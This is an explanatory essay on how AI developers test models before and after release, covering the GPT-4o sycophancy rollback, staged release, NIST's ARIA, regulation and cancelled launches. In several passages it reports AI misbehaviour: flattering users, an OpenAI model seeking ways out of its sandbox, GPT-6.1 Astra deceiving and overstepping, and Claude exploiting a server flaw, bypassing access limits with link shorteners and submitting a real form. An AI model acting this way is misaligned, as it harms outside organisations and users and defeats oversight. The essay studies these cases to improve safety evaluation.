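The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

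An A/B test is the kind of randomised comparison that Fresh and Shin recommend for measuring the effect of a conversation, but OpenAI's test measured the wrong outcome. Thumbs-up ratings and preferences show whether people like a reply, and people tend to like agreement. A larger trial would not have fixed this. OpenAI had also just trained the model on thumbs-up ratings, so they could hardly serve as an independent check.

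The ratings also came too early to show what happens over a long series of conversations. In its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### What trials with people add and cost

A trial with people can measure outcomes that don't appear in any transcript, such as whether someone makes a better decision or feels lonelier a month later. The main cost is the number of people it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each:

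n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in each group who have the outcome.

| Share with the old model | Share with the new model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | about 380 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 235,000 |

A trial with 1,298 people, like the Oxford one, can therefore detect large differences in common outcomes, but it can't show that a new model has doubled the rate of a rare harm.

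Companies can run live trials with millions of users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to a copy of an OpenAI post on Longterm Wiki, so a trial with 1% of them would include 5 million people. But a live trial usually records only what people do in the product. Researchers who recruit a few hundred volunteers can interview them, test them and follow them for weeks, which no company could do with millions of users.

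*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

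The study came out in March 2025, and a month later OpenAI released the sycophantic update. A company that issues five major updates a year can't easily run a four-week trial of each one, and the results for one version may not apply to the next.

Companies run controlled trials before release for a few severe risks. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The company decided that it could not rule out a serious risk and released the model with stricter safeguards. The trial could only assess written plans, because testing whether people could actually acquire a weapon would be unethical.

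### Interactive evaluation and the ARIA programme

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a general case for testing with people. It focuses on harms that develop through repeated use, even though a single reply may be harmless. Examples include an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, manipulation, and relying on a model so much that one stops thinking for oneself.

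Ibrahim and colleagues criticise existing tests for three reasons. Most tests are static, so nothing the model writes affects the next question. They assume that all users have the same experience. And they often lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what developers think they measure. The researchers want evaluations that use realistic situations, involve varied groups of people and measure effects on those people as well as the quality of the text.

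The GPT-4o update supports the last of these points especially well. OpenAI's A/B test had real users in a real situation, but it still failed because it measured approval. The paper proposes a way to evaluate models but doesn't test how much better this method would predict behaviour after release, so the argument for the method rests mostly on the failures of the alternatives.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to build such a method. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), launched in 2024, tests each application at three levels:

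- In model testing, testers check whether the application does what its developer claims.
- In red teaming, people deliberately try to make it break its rules.
- In field testing, people use it as they ordinarily would, and researchers study the good and bad effects.

The pilot, ARIA 0.1, used three low-risk tasks: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals for people with particular needs, and giving accurate travel advice. The first task stood in for protecting confidential information.

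The levels can reveal different failures in the same application. For example, a chatbot that must not give away plots might refuse to tell a model tester who dies in the last episode, and resist a red teamer who pretends to be the scriptwriter. But when an ordinary viewer who mainly likes the detective asks whether the second season is worth watching, the chatbot might reply that the detective isn't in it. The viewer wasn't trying to trick it, and a tester might never have thought of the question.

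In ARIA, trained assessors label the conversations, and the users who had them answer a questionnaire. Researchers can then compare the two, which matters because experts and users may disagree, as they did about Google's agent for preparing doctor's appointments. But NIST designed the pilot mainly to try out its testing environment. Finding out whether field tests predict harm better than model tests would require following the same applications after release.

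### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group, studies the results and then lets more people use it. Fortune (2025) gives the example of starting with internal testers before moving to a larger group of users. The developer sees real conversations between people and the new model, so it learns about the users' half (H) and the model's half (M) together. Replaying old conversations doesn't show how people respond to the new model.

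Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model causes harm in one of every 100,000 conversations:

| Stage | Conversations | Expected cases of harm | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Volunteers | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1% of users | 10 million | 100 | almost 100% |
| All users | 1 billion | 10,000 | almost 100% |

If the developer notices the problem during the third stage and fixes it before going further, about 100 people will have suffered harm instead of about 10,000. Stopping at the second stage would prevent even more harm, but with only one case expected, the developer could easily see none or dismiss a single case as chance.

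*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on difficult tasks for a long time and gave to some of its staff. Earlier models stopped and reported back when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. According to OpenAI, the new model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. The existing tests had not revealed these failures, so OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to write new tests, changed the training, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. Then it restored limited access.

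In this case, staged release let staff find the problem before customers did. OpenAI also found that when the model improved on the new tests, it behaved more safely in real use, which is good evidence that the tests measured something relevant. But the tests cover the failures staff had already seen, and an even more persistent model might fail in other ways.

The early groups may also use a model differently from everyone else. OpenAI's staff write a lot of code and understand the model's weaknesses, so their use is a poor guide to how a frightened patient would describe a headache. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned a voluntary "alpha" phase in which users could try models early and comment on them. People who volunteer are probably more enthusiastic and experienced than most users.

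A release stage can also be too short to reveal a problem. If a chatbot takes three weeks of daily use to make someone dependent on it, a one-week stage will miss the dependence, however many people take part. OpenAI expanded the GPT-4o update from its first users to all users in about a day, which left almost no time to learn from the early ones.

The greatest objection to staged release is moral, because it finds harm by letting it happen to a smaller number of people, who may not know they are helping to test a product. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, told Fortune that gradual releases may expose the public to harmful capabilities and behaviours before companies have fully dealt with them. The method also works only if the developer can withdraw the model. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on its own servers,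 but a company that publishes a model's weights can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

### A launch that tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. It had planned to launch the model in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people asked without checking back for instructions.

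OpenAI gave deception as one of its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that its practice had changed since GPT-4o. In 2025, the company used tests of deception and invented facts mostly to track progress, and the results could not directly stop a launch. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let such problems block a release even if they were hard to measure and users seemed happy.

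Nobody can check how good the underlying forecast was, because the release was cancelled. A company can compare the predicted rate of misbehaviour with the observed rate only once the public has used the model, so a needless cancellation looks the same as one that prevented great harm. The case does show that tests before release can produce strong enough evidence of some kinds of misbehaviour to change a commercial decision.

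OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out a staged process for the company's most capable models. During research, OpenAI keeps a model in a sandbox with no live internet access. One review must take place before staff can use the model, and another before its public release. While staff use it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, the company has to guard against misuse by outsiders as well as misbehaviour by the model.

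These reviews draw on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls them an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those industries do, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Aircraft engineers can often argue from the known properties of the parts, but OpenAI has to argue from tests of the whole model, which may not be valid for a more capable one.

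### Tests that affected people outside the company

The more closely a test resembles real use, the more easily it can do real harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on other organisations' websites, including those of US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool.

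Anthropic notified each government agency involved. It judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less serious than security incidents it had reported in July and September. In the July incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

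Volunteers in a trial can agree to take part, and ChatGPT users choose to use ChatGPT, but the organisations whose websites Claude acted on during Anthropic's internal tests had made no such choice. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use, in which the model will have web access.

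Developers can replace live sites with copies or have another model imitate them, as OpenAI did for coding tools in its deployment simulation. Good imitations reduce the conflict between safety and realism, but building one for every website an agent might visit would be a huge task.

### Official requirements

Governments have begun to ask for evidence before and after release. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models, those that could cause large-scale harm.

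A company that signs the code must assess such risks before release and decide whether they are acceptable. It can use benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and trials that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and emergent properties, which a fixed list of questions can't test for. The company reports its findings to the EU's AI Office.

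After release, the company must keep gathering evidence from sources such as user feedback, incident reports and outside researchers. The code lists staged access as a possible safeguard, with more people gaining access as monitoring results come in. The company must report any serious incident the model may have caused, within two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

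Companies must also keep their risk reports up to date. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to review its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report if further post-training changes the model's capabilities or if a new integration, such as access to other software, increases the risk. These updates are sensible because a test result applies only to one version of a model in one setting.

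The rules concentrate on extreme harm, however. The EU code names four risks that every company must assess: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies also have to look for other large-scale risks, but an overly agreeable chatbot may not seem like one. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which OpenAI (2026) lists among the laws its framework is meant to satisfy, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An overly agreeable chatbot might do a little harm to each of a million people without causing such an incident.

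The US federal government also reviews some new models before release. The process is officially voluntary, but Tech Brew reported in 2026 that it was starting to look less optional. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly wrote in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why officials find it hard to write requirements for AI, though it sets none itself. AI develops quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may impose useless rules, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma". It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Its answer is to use several layers of protection, including tests, safeguards and monitoring, so that safety doesn't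 depend on any one of them.

### Delay, or learn from use?

Some people conclude from the poor record of prediction that companies should wait longer before releasing a model, and extra time can help. In April 2025, eight people who tested models for OpenAI, as staff or outsiders, said they now had "just days" for work that would normally take several months. TechBriefly (2025) reported that they had been given six months to test GPT-4 and had found some worrying capabilities only after two months. If they had been given only days, the model would have been released before they found those capabilities.

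Others argue that further testing has limits, because some behaviour appears only when people use the model. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that real use helps it notice subtle problems such as changes in tone. It also wrote that requests to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had become more common over the previous year. A test based on the previous year's conversations would therefore have given these requests too little weight.

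The update gives each side some support. Six more months of the same tests would not have revealed the sycophancy, since none of them measured it. But finding it didn't require public use. OpenAI's instructions to its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk, and some of its expert testers had noticed that something was wrong. A week spent following up their impressions with a new test might have been enough.

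How long to wait therefore depends partly on what the developer would do with the time and partly on how bad the first failures would be. Suppose a company always notices a problem after ten cases. If each case is a badly worded email, learning from use does little harm, and a long delay would needlessly deprive millions of people of a better product. But ten cases are far too many if each is a suicide or an attack on a power grid. The company can then justify a release only with evidence gathered beforehand, even if that evidence is imperfect and the delay is expensive.
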